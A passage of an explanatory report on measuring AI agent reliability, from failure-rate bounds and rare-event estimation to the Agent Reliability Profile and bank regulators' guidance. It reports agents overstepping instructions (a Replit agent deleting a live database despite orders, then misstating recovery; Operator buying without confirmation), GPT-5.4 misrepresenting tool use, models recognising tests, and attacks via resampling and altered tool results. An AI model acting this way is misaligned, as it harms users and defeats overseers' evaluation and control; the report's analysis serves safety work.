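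If a firm runs a trading agent 300 times and sees no failures, it can't rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000. An agent with that rate would complete 300 runs without failing about 74% of the time.

If each run fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ clean runs is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

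The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. The probability that the true rate is below the bound isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the firm had reason to believe before the test.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows if the agent handles a million accounts once |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | About 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | About 10,000 |
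| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 100 |

The last column multiplies the number of accounts by the failure rate, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) recommends for converting test results into expected incidents. If the agent checks a million accounts on each of 250 trading days, a rate of 1 in 1,000 means 250,000 failures a year. If the agent fails once during the test, the firm would need about 4,740 runs instead of 3,000 to show a rate below 1 in 1,000.

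A test that finds no failures is still good evidence that common failures are absent. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) illustrates this with AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 100 requests would have only a 0.5% chance of passing all 520, while one that does so once in 1,000 would have a 59% chance. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a proposed test of agents that manage computer networks, uses the same reasoning to plan its size. It needs a few hundred runs in each condition to support the claim that an agent does damage in fewer than 1% of runs.

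### When 3,000 runs count for fewer

Test runs are rarely independent. A tester short of time might write 120 client accounts and make 25 slightly different versions of each, which gives 3,000 runs. If the agent misunderstands one account, it will probably misunderstand several of the other versions too. Kaur borrows a correction from survey statistics:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

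Here $m$ is the number of versions in each group, and $\rho$ measures how far runs in the same group succeed or fail together. With 25 versions per group and a modest $\rho$ of 0.1, the 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 880 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.34%. If the versions in each group always succeed or fail together, the runs are equivalent to only 120 independent ones, and the bound is 2.5%.

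The correction is approximate, and it is hard to apply when testing has found no failures, because the tester can't measure whether failures cluster. Developers also rarely publish what an outsider would need to apply it. Kaur reviewed nine public safety documents, and none reported how far the results depended on one another.

Failures can also cluster in time. Suppose one agent mishandles a random 1,000 of its million accounts every day. Another handles every account correctly on 999 days out of 1,000 and mishandles all of them on the remaining day because its price feed is wrong. Both have a failure rate of 0.1%. A test of 3,000 accounts on one day has a 95% chance of catching at least one of the first agent's mistakes, but it will almost certainly miss the second agent's fault. To have the same 95% chance of catching that fault, the firm would need to test the agent on 3,000 trading days,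 which would take about 12 years.

Betterment's coding errors showed that shared faults are likely in this business. An AI model that many clients use could misread the same news item for all of them. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to the US government, adds that when agents use each other's output, the rest can accept one agent's mistake as a premise.

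A failure rate also leaves out how much each failure costs. An agent that makes a $5 mistake on 1 account in 100 costs clients $50,000 per million accounts. One that makes a $20,000 mistake on 1 account in 10,000 fails a hundredth as often but costs them $2 million. A test of 3,000 runs would almost certainly reveal the $5 mistake but has only a 26% chance of revealing the $20,000 one.

### Searching for failures

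Testers can find rare failures faster by giving the agent cases chosen to trigger them, such as an account with a recent sale, an outdated price or a message written to mislead it. This is the best way to find failures to fix, but it doesn't measure how often they will happen in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that a search can find failures too rare to matter in practice and can miss common ones by testing the wrong cases.

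How reassuring is a search that finds nothing? Kaur's answer depends on how the same search would do against a model known to be unsafe and against one known to be acceptable. Suppose a team would produce harmful behaviour in 90% of attempts on the unsafe model and 10% on the acceptable one. If it finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were, since

$$\frac{1-0.9}{1-0.1} = \frac{1}{9}$$

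A fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to shift the odds as much between a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 and one of 1 in 2,000. But if the team would also succeed in 85% of attempts on the acceptable model, finding nothing lowers the odds that the model is unacceptable by only a third.

These percentages are illustrative. Real ones are hard to get because the tester has to try the search on a model that is known to have the flaw. Kaur also warns that a search in which an expert sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, counts as one trial, not 100.

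### Reweighting difficult cases

A tester can estimate how much difficult cases add to the overall failure rate by multiplying the failure rate on those cases by their share of all cases. Suppose 1% of a firm's accounts have a recent sale that makes the wash-sale rule relevant. The firm tests an agent on 1,000 such accounts and sees 20 failures, a rate of 2%. These cases then add 0.02 percentage points to the overall failure rate, or one failure per 5,000 of all the firm's accounts. The firm would have needed to test about 100,000 randomly chosen accounts to see 20 such failures.

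The firm still needs to test ordinary accounts, since reweighting saves work only if the tester already knows where most failures occur. If the firm also tests 1,000 ordinary accounts and sees no failures, their failure rate could still be 0.3%, which is 15 times the contribution of the difficult cases.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply the idea to a model's replies. They change the model's internal activity to make harmful replies more likely, sample from the altered model, and then correct for the alteration:

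$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

For each of the $k$ replies, $h_i$ is 1 if reply $x_i$ is harmful and 0 if not, $p(x_i)$ is the probability that the original model would write it, and $q(x_i)$ is the probability that the altered model would. If 200 of 1,000 replies are harmful, and the altered model was 2,000 times more likely than the original to write each of them, the original model's rate of harmful replies is $0.2/2000$, or 1 in 10,000.

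The method matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. However, the experiments covered only single replies from small open models, and the method needs access to the model's weights, which a brokerage using Claude or GPT doesn't have. It also relies on the altered model failing in the same ways as the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the estimates can become very unstable if the altered model rarely produces some kinds of failure. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids the altered model by sampling only from the original and devoting more of the computation to unfinished replies that seem likely to end in failure.

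Even an accurate estimate may apply only to one wording of a request. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to trick the target, the chance of a harmful reply often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, the chance rose from 1.4 in 10 million to 1.4 in 1,000.

### Extrapolating from the worst results

Jones and colleagues use the worst test results to predict even worse ones. For each request in a test, they estimate the probability that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but a few are larger, and a bigger set of requests will usually include a worse one. If $Q(n)$ is the probability for the worst request one would expect among $n$, their method assumes that

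$$-\ln Q(n) = c\,n^{-\alpha}$$

when $n$ is large, where $c$ and $\alpha$ come from the ten worst requests in the test.

For example, suppose the worst request in 100 typically has a failure probability of 0.1%, and the worst in 1,000 has 1%. The values of $-\ln Q$ are 6.9 and 4.6, so a tenfold increase in requests cuts the value by a third. If the next two tenfold increases do the same, the value falls to 3.1 and then 2.0. The tester would therefore forecast a failure probability of about 5% for the worst request in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000, without having seen any request that fails more than 1% of the time.

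The researchers tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the results, were too low 72% of the time, probably because ordinary requests do not predict extreme ones well.

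An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten is useful for deciding whether to investigate further, but too imprecise for a firm choosing between accepting 100 failures and 1,000. The method also assumes that future requests will be like those in the test and that the trend found in the test will continue beyond it. Jones and colleagues didn't test how well the method works when the kind of request changes, and their experiments didn't involve agents using tools.

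### Forecasts checked against real use

The "deployments" in those experiments were larger sets of machine-written requests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) made the comparison a firm would want, between predictions and real use. They had access to about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, from four model releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

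The researchers take real conversations between users and an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then counts misbehaviour in 20 categories, such as sexual content that breaks the rules or deceiving the user about tool use. After the new model's release, the researchers count misbehaviour in its real conversations in the same way. For GPT-5.4, they finalised their predictions before looking at the real rates.

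Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time in the categories that OpenAI's usual safety test also covers. The usual test, which consists of prompts that caused trouble in the past, was right only 54% of the time.

The next table shows how often the GPT-5.4 forecasts were closer to the real rate than two simpler predictions.

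| Categories of misbehaviour | Closer than assuming no change | Closer than a forecast from the usual test |
|---|---|---|
| All | 11 of 20 | 6 of 9 |
| Rate changed by at least 1.5 times | 8 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
| Rate changed by less | 3 of 9 | 2 of 5 |

Overall, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change, contrary to the researchers' prediction. They did better when the rates changed most, which is when a forecast is most useful.

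The largest forecasting error involved GPT-5.4, which sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the test software and the real service. With a perfect copy of the service, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. Tests of an investment agent on a copy of a broker's system could be wrong for the same reason if the copy handled partly filled orders or delayed prices differently.

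The study also found that the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 of the 20 categories between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The browser trick did not exist before GPT-5.1. In the typical category, though, rates varied more while a single model was in use than between successive models, perhaps because OpenAI also changed the model's instructions during that time. Retesting only when the model's name changes would therefore miss much of this variation. Princeton University recommends retesting at regular intervals.

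This is the best evidence that tests can predict failures in use, but it mostly concerns single chat replies and excludes business customers and OpenAI's coding agent. The researchers separately simulated tool results for the coding agent, realistically enough that another model picked the simulated run as the real one 49.5% of the time. This realism doesn't yet show that forecasts for a new agent would be accurate. The method is also unlikely to find very rare disasters, because a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

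### Users who are easier than real ones

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench with 451 people and kept the same agent, which ran on GPT-5.2. It succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people and on up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

The simulated customers were more polite than people and gave more information at once, which left the agent fewer chances to misunderstand. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. A simulated customer might begin with a name, email address and order number, while a person might say only that they need help with a return.

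Tests with simulated customers can underestimate an agent on difficult tasks and overestimate it on easier ones. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested an agent built on GPT-4o with people in four countries. The agent succeeded with 31% of US participants on tasks it never completed in simulation, but with only 39% on tasks it completed 60% of the time in simulation. The average gap between simulated and human results was 15 percentage points. The agent also did worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39%) than with speakers of Standard American English (51%), a difference that would not show up in a test with one simulated customer.

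The people in both studies were playing assigned roles, and someone trying to recover their own money might behave differently. Checking the simulators more carefully may not be enough. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) altered a simulated user to give one agent more favourable feedback. This changed the agents' scores and rankings, but none of the four sets of checks detected the alteration.

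### Hostile inputs

Some users deliberately try to make an agent fail, and they can try repeatedly. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B. The model answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it gave its single most likely reply to each, but it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% when they sampled 10,000 replies per request. Testing each request once would greatly underestimate what a persistent attacker could get.

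An attacker can also interfere with an agent's tools and data. Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026) used *AgentWorld*, a simulation from PayPal, to disrupt an agent's tasks in four ways. They attributed 46% of the total risk to system problems such as timeouts, 38% to blocked or altered tool results, and 16% to misleading messages and corrupted records. These results suggest that tests should cover more than hostile prompts, but the percentages are rough because the experiment covered only five tasks.

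Nobody can say how closely such tests match real attacks. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with about 9,000 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another about three times as much as they resembled the queries. But the user queries were mostly ordinary ones, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to use instead.

### Tests that a model can recognise

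If a model can tell a test from real use, its behaviour in the test may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of conversations and tasks and asked whether each came from a test. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from standard tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Simulated conversations that started from real users' messages were much harder to tell from real ones.

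In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with 12 models. Given one record from a test and one from real use, the models would rate the test record as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were each their company's best at this.

These results measure whether a model can recognise a test, and a model that does so may still behave normally. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers changed models' internal signals of being tested. Safety-related behaviour also changed, but the size and direction of the change depended on the model. Testers therefore can't correct for recognition by assuming that models will always behave worse in real use.

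Checking whether a model mentions being tested is not a very reliable way to find out whether it can identify a test. When the UK's AI Security Institute asked the models after each interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of the tests, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned a test unprompted in only 2.3% of runs, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic chose not to publish full results from one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often mentioned being tested, and the company did not trust the results to represent its real behaviour.

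More realistic tests help only up to a point. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) observes that some risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't do yet, so a model could reasonably suspect a test however realistic it is. In more ordinary work, if an investment agent correctly handles an invented client with exactly $100,000 and two funds, a firm still can't assume that it will be as careful with a real account.

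### Could a test have caught these failures?

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, a company that hosts software projects. He had told the agent to make no more changes. According to his posts at the time, it deleted the live database anyway and then said, wrongly, that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would separate development databases from live ones.

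A tester could have given the agent a copy of a live database, told it to change nothing, triggered an unexpected error, and checked the database afterwards. That might have revealed the failure if it was common, but Lemkin had been using the agent for days, and a short test might not have reproduced the situation. A much simpler check would have been whether the agent's credentials allowed it to delete live data. This doesn't require running the model, and the result doesn't vary between attempts.

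A year later, the Russian site SecurityLab reported a similar failure, in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and backups recovered only part of the data. The permissions check was still necessary even though the model was better.

In February 2025, *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser, to find cheap eggs. It ordered a dozen for $31.43, including delivery and other charges, without asking for the confirmation that OpenAI had said the agent would seek before a purchase.

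It is easy to design a test for whether an agent makes purchases without approval. Testers can give it a saved payment card, ask it to find a price, and check that it has placed no order. Detecting a rare failure might still take many runs. If the agent placed an unapproved order in an average of one in 1,000 such requests, a test of 500 requests would have a 61% chance of missing the problem. A purchase button that worked only after the user's approval would prevent these orders whatever the failure rate.

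Neither case gives a failure rate, because nobody outside the companies knows how many similar tasks succeeded. News reports also favour dramatic failures over small ones, such as a slightly wrong order that no customer notices. Researchers at Princeton University therefore recommend an incident-reporting system like the one used in aviation.

### Trials with real accounts

Tests lack some conditions that exist only in real use, including live prices, the broker's actual software, confused clients and real attackers. A firm can safely expose the agent to some of these by running it in "shadow" mode, in which the agent sees real accounts and proposes trades but the software sends none of them.

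*Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026) points out that a shadow run can test speed and proposed actions, but needs further assumptions when later conditions depend on earlier actions. If the agent proposes selling $4,000 of stocks on Monday, the account it sees on Tuesday will be wrong because the shadow run doesn't carry out the sale. The firm also won't find out whether the agent would have noticed a partly filled order or placed the same order twice after a timeout.

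The next step is to let the agent trade for a few clients within strict limits, with someone watching. Suppose it manages 1,000 accounts for 20 trading days, with no order above $50 and no power to withdraw money. If the 20,000 daily checks found no failures and were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.015%, or about 1 in 6,700. This bound would apply to real clients and software, unlike one from tests on invented accounts.

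But the same trial covers only 20 days of market conditions. A fault that hits every account on one day in 100 would have an 82% chance of not appearing during the trial. The $50 limit also means that the firm is testing only small orders, and an agent that handles those safely may not be safe once the limit is gone. In a shadow run, the agent can propose orders of any size.

A trial is most useful when the firm can stop the agent quickly and reverse what it has done. People may be too slow to stop it, and in two reported cases only a software limit would have worked in time. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that an agent in the coding tool Cursor erased a company's database in nine seconds. Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*.

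A firm also cannot always repair the damage an agent causes. Buying back shares that an agent sold by mistake may cost more than the sale raised. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season and left the show unable to air. Williams and colleagues raise the same objection to letting an unreleased model act on live systems, since the evaluation could cause the harm it was meant to predict.

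## What evidence should be required before an agent may act on its own?

Testing cannot show that an agent will never fail, so someone has to decide how much evidence is enough. As of the end of 2026, financial regulators mostly leave that decision to the firms that use agents.

The fullest proposal for finance is the Agent Reliability Profile, which Hsu and colleagues set out in the same working draft as their autonomy tiers. The profile comes from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers that builds AI benchmarks. MLCommons says the working group behind it includes several banks. Michael Hsu, who co-chairs the group, was once acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks.

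### A claim that can be proved wrong

A Profile makes one claim about one deployment, which is that the agent works reliably within a stated scope. Hsu and colleagues write the scope as

$$S = (T, O, A^+, A^-, C)$$

where $T$ is the autonomy tier, $O$ is the setting in which the agent works, $A^+$ and $A^-$ are the permitted and prohibited actions, and $C$ is the set of controls. The claim doesn't extend to the same model at another firm, or to the same agent with an extra tool.

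Each part of the claim can fail separately. The part about the setting fails if the agent carries on after meeting a case outside that setting. The part about actions fails if the agent's credentials allow a prohibited action, even one it has never tried. The part about controls fails if a documented limit is missing from the running software.

A tester can check credentials and settings without running the agent, which may be the most useful part of the proposal. Such a check could have exposed the risk in the Replit case.

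Hsu and colleagues rank 12 classes of actions, mostly by how hard they are to undo. Reading data comes first, trades that the firm can still cancel come eighth, moving money comes ninth, and creating other agents comes last. Judged by actions alone, an unsupervised agent that only reads is less risky than an assistant that drafts wire transfers for one-click approval.

A Profile also has floors, which are pass-or-fail conditions that good results elsewhere cannot offset. For example, if one floor is that the agent never tries to withdraw a client's money, an agent that attempts one withdrawal gets no Profile, even if it handles 99.9% of accounts correctly.

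### An illustrative Profile for a rebalancing agent

Both agents in the draft's worked examples, a coding agent and one that sorts financial-crime alerts, need human approval. The example below, including all its numbers, is invented and describes an agent that works alone.

The firm manages 100,000 retirement accounts, each divided between a stock fund and a bond fund. On an ordinary day, about 2,000 accounts need rebalancing. Both are mutual funds that trade once a day after the market closes, so the firm can cancel an order until then.

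| Part of the Profile | Entry |
|---|---|
| Autonomy tier | T4: the agent trades without approval, within software limits |
| Setting | US retirement accounts that hold only the two approved funds |
| Permitted actions | Read holdings, targets and prices; calculate trades; write to the log; buy and sell the two funds |
| Prohibited actions | Withdraw money; change a client's target; contact clients; trade anything else; change permissions; create other agents |
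| Trade limits | No order above 5% of an account; no more than 5,000 accounts traded in a day |
| Other controls | Two price sources that agree within 1%; credentials that cannot withdraw money; a log of every tool call |
| Safe state | Cancel open orders, block new ones, list unfinished trades and alert a named adviser |
| Floors | No attempt at a prohibited action; safe state reached in every fault test; agent stops on at least 99% of accounts outside its setting; wrong or missed rebalances below 1 in 1,000 |
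| Expiry | One month, or sooner if a change voids the claim |
| Changes that void the claim | A new model or scaffold version; a new fund or type of account; a higher limit; a new tool or permission; the loss of a control |

The price check covers errors too small for the order limit to catch, such as the earlier $1,440 sale based on a stock price 10% too low. It would have blocked that order unless both sources relied on the same faulty supplier.

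The daily limit on accounts would stop a shared fault from reaching most clients at once. It would also stop the agent after a real market crash, when far more than 5,000 accounts might need rebalancing. The firm would then need people ready to take over.

Stopping can cause problems too. Suppose the agent sells $4,000 of the stock fund on Monday and plans to buy bonds with the money on Tuesday. If a fault stops it overnight, the client is left holding $4,000 in cash. The safe state therefore includes a list of unfinished trades, and a good test would interrupt the agent between the sale and the purchase.

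At 500,000 rebalances a year, a limit of 1 error in 1,000 would still allow about 500 errors. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent meets this limit takes about 3,000 independent, error-free runs. If the firm could accept only 10 errors a year, it would need a limit of 1 in 50,000 and about 150,000 such runs.

### Levels of assurance

Hsu and colleagues define three levels of evidence:

- Level 1, "asserted": the firm compiles its own documents and settings, and a named owner signs the result. Nobody runs the agent.
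- Level 2, "validated": the firm tests the agent in its own environment.
- Level 3, "verified": a qualified independent assessor runs those tests.

Wealthfront's case shows the difference between Levels 1 and 2. Its promise to watch for wash sales could have gone into a Level 1 Profile as the owner's statement, although comparing the promise with the software might have revealed that the check didn't exist. A Level 2 test could have exposed the missing check by selling a fund at a loss and requesting a repurchase a week later.

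A deployment can have different levels for its tier, setting, actions and controls. The headline level is the lowest of the four:

$$L_{\text{headline}} = \min\{L_T, L_O, L_A, L_C\}$$

Suppose an independent assessor confirms that the rebalancing agent cannot withdraw money, which gives Level 3 for actions. The firm itself tests the safe state and the setting, which gives Level 2 for each, but nobody tests the trade limits, so controls stay at Level 1. The headline is Level 1 rather than the average of Level 2 because the 5% limit might exist only in a document, and proof that the agent can't withdraw money doesn't prevent an oversized order.

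The level describes the quality of the evidence, not the reliability of the agent. A firm could reach Level 3 by setting lax minimum standards and meeting them in front of an independent assessor.

A separate benchmark flag is used for comparisons between firms. To earn it, an agent must be run by an independent assessor in a shared environment with hidden scenarios that change over time. The results are comparable because every agent faces the same conditions, but those conditions differ from each firm's real systems. A rebalancing agent could beat its rivals on the benchmark and still fail with its own broker's software, so the flag doesn't raise the headline level.

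### Other ways to decide

The main alternatives differ in what they need someone to measure.

| Approach | When the agent may act | What it assumes someone can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Reliability Profile | When the evidence supports a claim about one deployment | Whether tests, settings and controls match real use |
| Minimum scores that rise with autonomy | When it passes the minimum for its use | Failure rates on representative tasks, including very low ones |
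| Human approval | When a person accepts the action | How many bad proposals reviewers catch, and which actions are consequential |
| Gradual release | When a smaller release has gone well | Failures in live use, soon enough to limit the damage |

Rabanser and colleagues recommend minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot to full use, with stricter requirements for agents that work alone. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may help someone who checks its work, but it would be unacceptable without supervision. Setting the minimum in advance stops a firm from lowering its standards after a disappointing test. Aviation has long used such minimums, and US regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

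In a letter to NIST, Rabanser and other researchers at Princeton University add that a chatbot that handles financial transactions should need higher consistency and safety scores than an internal research assistant. Very low failure rates are hard to measure, however. Demonstrating 99.999%, the top of the range they suggest for critical uses, would take about 300,000 runs without a failure, and their own τ-bench test has 26 tasks. MLCommons (2026) also considers existing benchmarks unsuitable for decisions about real deployments.

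Human approval doesn't require anyone to know the agent's failure rate. A reviewer can also stop mistakes that no tester thought of. Rabanser and colleagues credit human review with making coding assistants widely usable despite imperfect reliability.

In the rebalancing example, reviewing each of 2,000 accounts for one minute would take 33 hours a day, or more than four full-time employees, and their attention would still lapse at times. The firm could review only orders above 3% of an account, but the mistaken $1,440 sale would then go through without review. Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) reports that firms at Bank of England roundtables wanted to rely more on testing, monitoring and guardrails as agents spread, which would presumably also reduce their spending on reviewers.

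Gradual release tests the agent in real use while strict limits contain the damage. But it works only if the firm notices failures, and Betterment missed its two coding errors for more than two and a half years. A firm monitoring the rebalancing agent should therefore check the agent's orders and also count the accounts that have drifted too far without an order.

Another possibility is to compensate people when an agent fails. Fortune (2026) describes ARS, a proposed protocol that would lock up funds and govern how users claim reimbursement. Its designers expect the main bottleneck to be pricing the risk accurately, which would require estimating how often agents fail and how much each failure costs.

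A firm can combine these approaches in a Profile by setting minimum scores, including human approval among the controls, and using a limited release to gather evidence.

### What authorities require

None of the authorities below requires an agent to reach a particular success rate.

The Federal Reserve and two other US banking agencies issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) in April 2026. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", so banks must use their general risk management to choose controls for these systems. Even for conventional models, the guidance sets no enforceable standards and refers to each bank's own performance thresholds, though regulators can still act against illegal or unsafe practices.

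The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, was one of the three agencies. It announced in a companion bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that the agencies planned to request information about banks' use of AI, including agents.

In November, the OCC (2026) published a framework for its examiners that covers agents. It uses the term "super intelligence" for what US law previously called artificial intelligence, so the framework isn't limited to unusually capable systems. Its main principle is that controls could increase with the consequences of failure. A simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may therefore be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps draft internal documents.

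The OCC's framework creates no new requirements for banks, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), but it suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm.

Banks can expect examiners to ask about AI even without binding standards. Tolomia (2026), in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*, reports that federal examiners ask about AI governance, vendors and emergency off-switches during routine examinations. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, describes the list of questions and risk tiers that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, now have of their own. Independent robo-advisers and brokers answer to the SEC and FINRA instead.

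The EU AI Act comes closer to requiring a number. Article 9 requires developers of high-risk systems to test them against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance, but lets developers decide which are appropriate. Hsu and colleagues point out that the Act also requires human oversight without defining a scale of autonomy. The Act's high-risk uses include personal credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance but not portfolio management, so those rules probably wouldn't cover the rebalancing agent.

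The Monetary Authority of Singapore and industry partners published a reference model for financial agents in July 2026. As Hsu and colleagues describe it, software checks the agent's identity, authority and risk thresholds before each action and keeps a tamper-evident log. Those thresholds determine whether an individual trade may go ahead, but they don't set how often the agent must be right.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones, such as the duty to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. It also started a scheme in which firms can test AI in live markets with its support, a form of gradual release.

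In the United States, NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative prioritizes security evaluations, agent identity and making systems work together. Hsu and colleagues at Princeton University say that NIST's general framework for managing AI risk contains no reliability metric or threshold. In their letter, they recommend that NIST write guidelines linking the dimensions of reliability to particular settings, such as healthcare or finance.

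### Would these requirements work?

If each test run of the rebalancing agent cost 50 cents, 3,000 runs a month would cost $1,500. Building realistic accounts and faults for the tests, and paying an independent assessor, would probably cost much more. MLCommons expects that it would take "immense effort" for benchmarks to achieve reasonable coverage of risk and reliability.

Hsu and colleagues want Level 1 to be cheap enough for every agent and Level 3 to be used for riskier ones. They would reconsider the project if Profiles proved expensive to produce or of little use in making decisions. For firms where thousands of employees build agents on a shared platform, they propose a Profile for the platform, with limits that apply to every agent on it. This would save work, but one defect in the platform's claim would undermine all the Profiles that depend on it.

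A firm can also improve its scores without making its agent more useful. An agent that never trades is consistent and breaks no trading limit, which is why the illustrative Profile counts missed rebalances as failures. A firm could also define the setting so narrowly that it contains only easy accounts. That is reasonable if the agent is used only there, but misleading if the firm advertises the result for all its clients. Rabanser and colleagues warn that improving the metrics without fixing the underlying failures could create a false sense of security.

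There is little evidence for where to set the thresholds. Hsu and colleagues require an agent to recognise cases outside its setting at a rate "above the mandatory threshold", but don't say what that threshold should be. Their open questions include how often to repeat a test and which measures best predict real incidents. A firm can still start from the harm it is willing to accept, as in the calculation from 10 errors a year. The resulting floor is useful only if failure rates in tests carry over to real accounts, and Hsu and colleagues accept that benchmarks have a persistent weakness here.

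Levels 1 and 2 include self-assessment, and firms have an incentive to classify their agents favourably. Hsu and colleagues would treat claims without evidence as unprofiled. Some firms with older systems may be unable to list every tool an agent can reach, which the draft treats as a reason for close scrutiny. Level 3 should help, but the draft leaves open who would qualify as an assessor and how to handle conflicts of interest. An assessor whom the firm chooses and pays would still have a reason to be lenient.

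If the vendor replaces the model, the rebalancing agent's Profile lapses until the firm retests the agent. The firm could keep using the old version during the tests if the vendor still offers it. Otherwise, it must stop rebalancing or send 2,000 accounts a day to employees who may be out of practice.

An agent's behaviour can also change between model updates, as OpenAI found with ChatGPT. Hsu and colleagues suggest Profiles could instead expire after a set number of days unless the firm renews them, though they acknowledge an agent can still change between tests.

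Even a current Level 3 Profile would not show that a client has the right portfolio. Hsu and colleagues limit the claim to operational reliability and leave fairness, explainability, data governance, consumer compliance and cybersecurity to other frameworks. The rebalancing agent could keep a client at exactly 60% in stocks for years and meet every floor without detecting that she should have held 40%.
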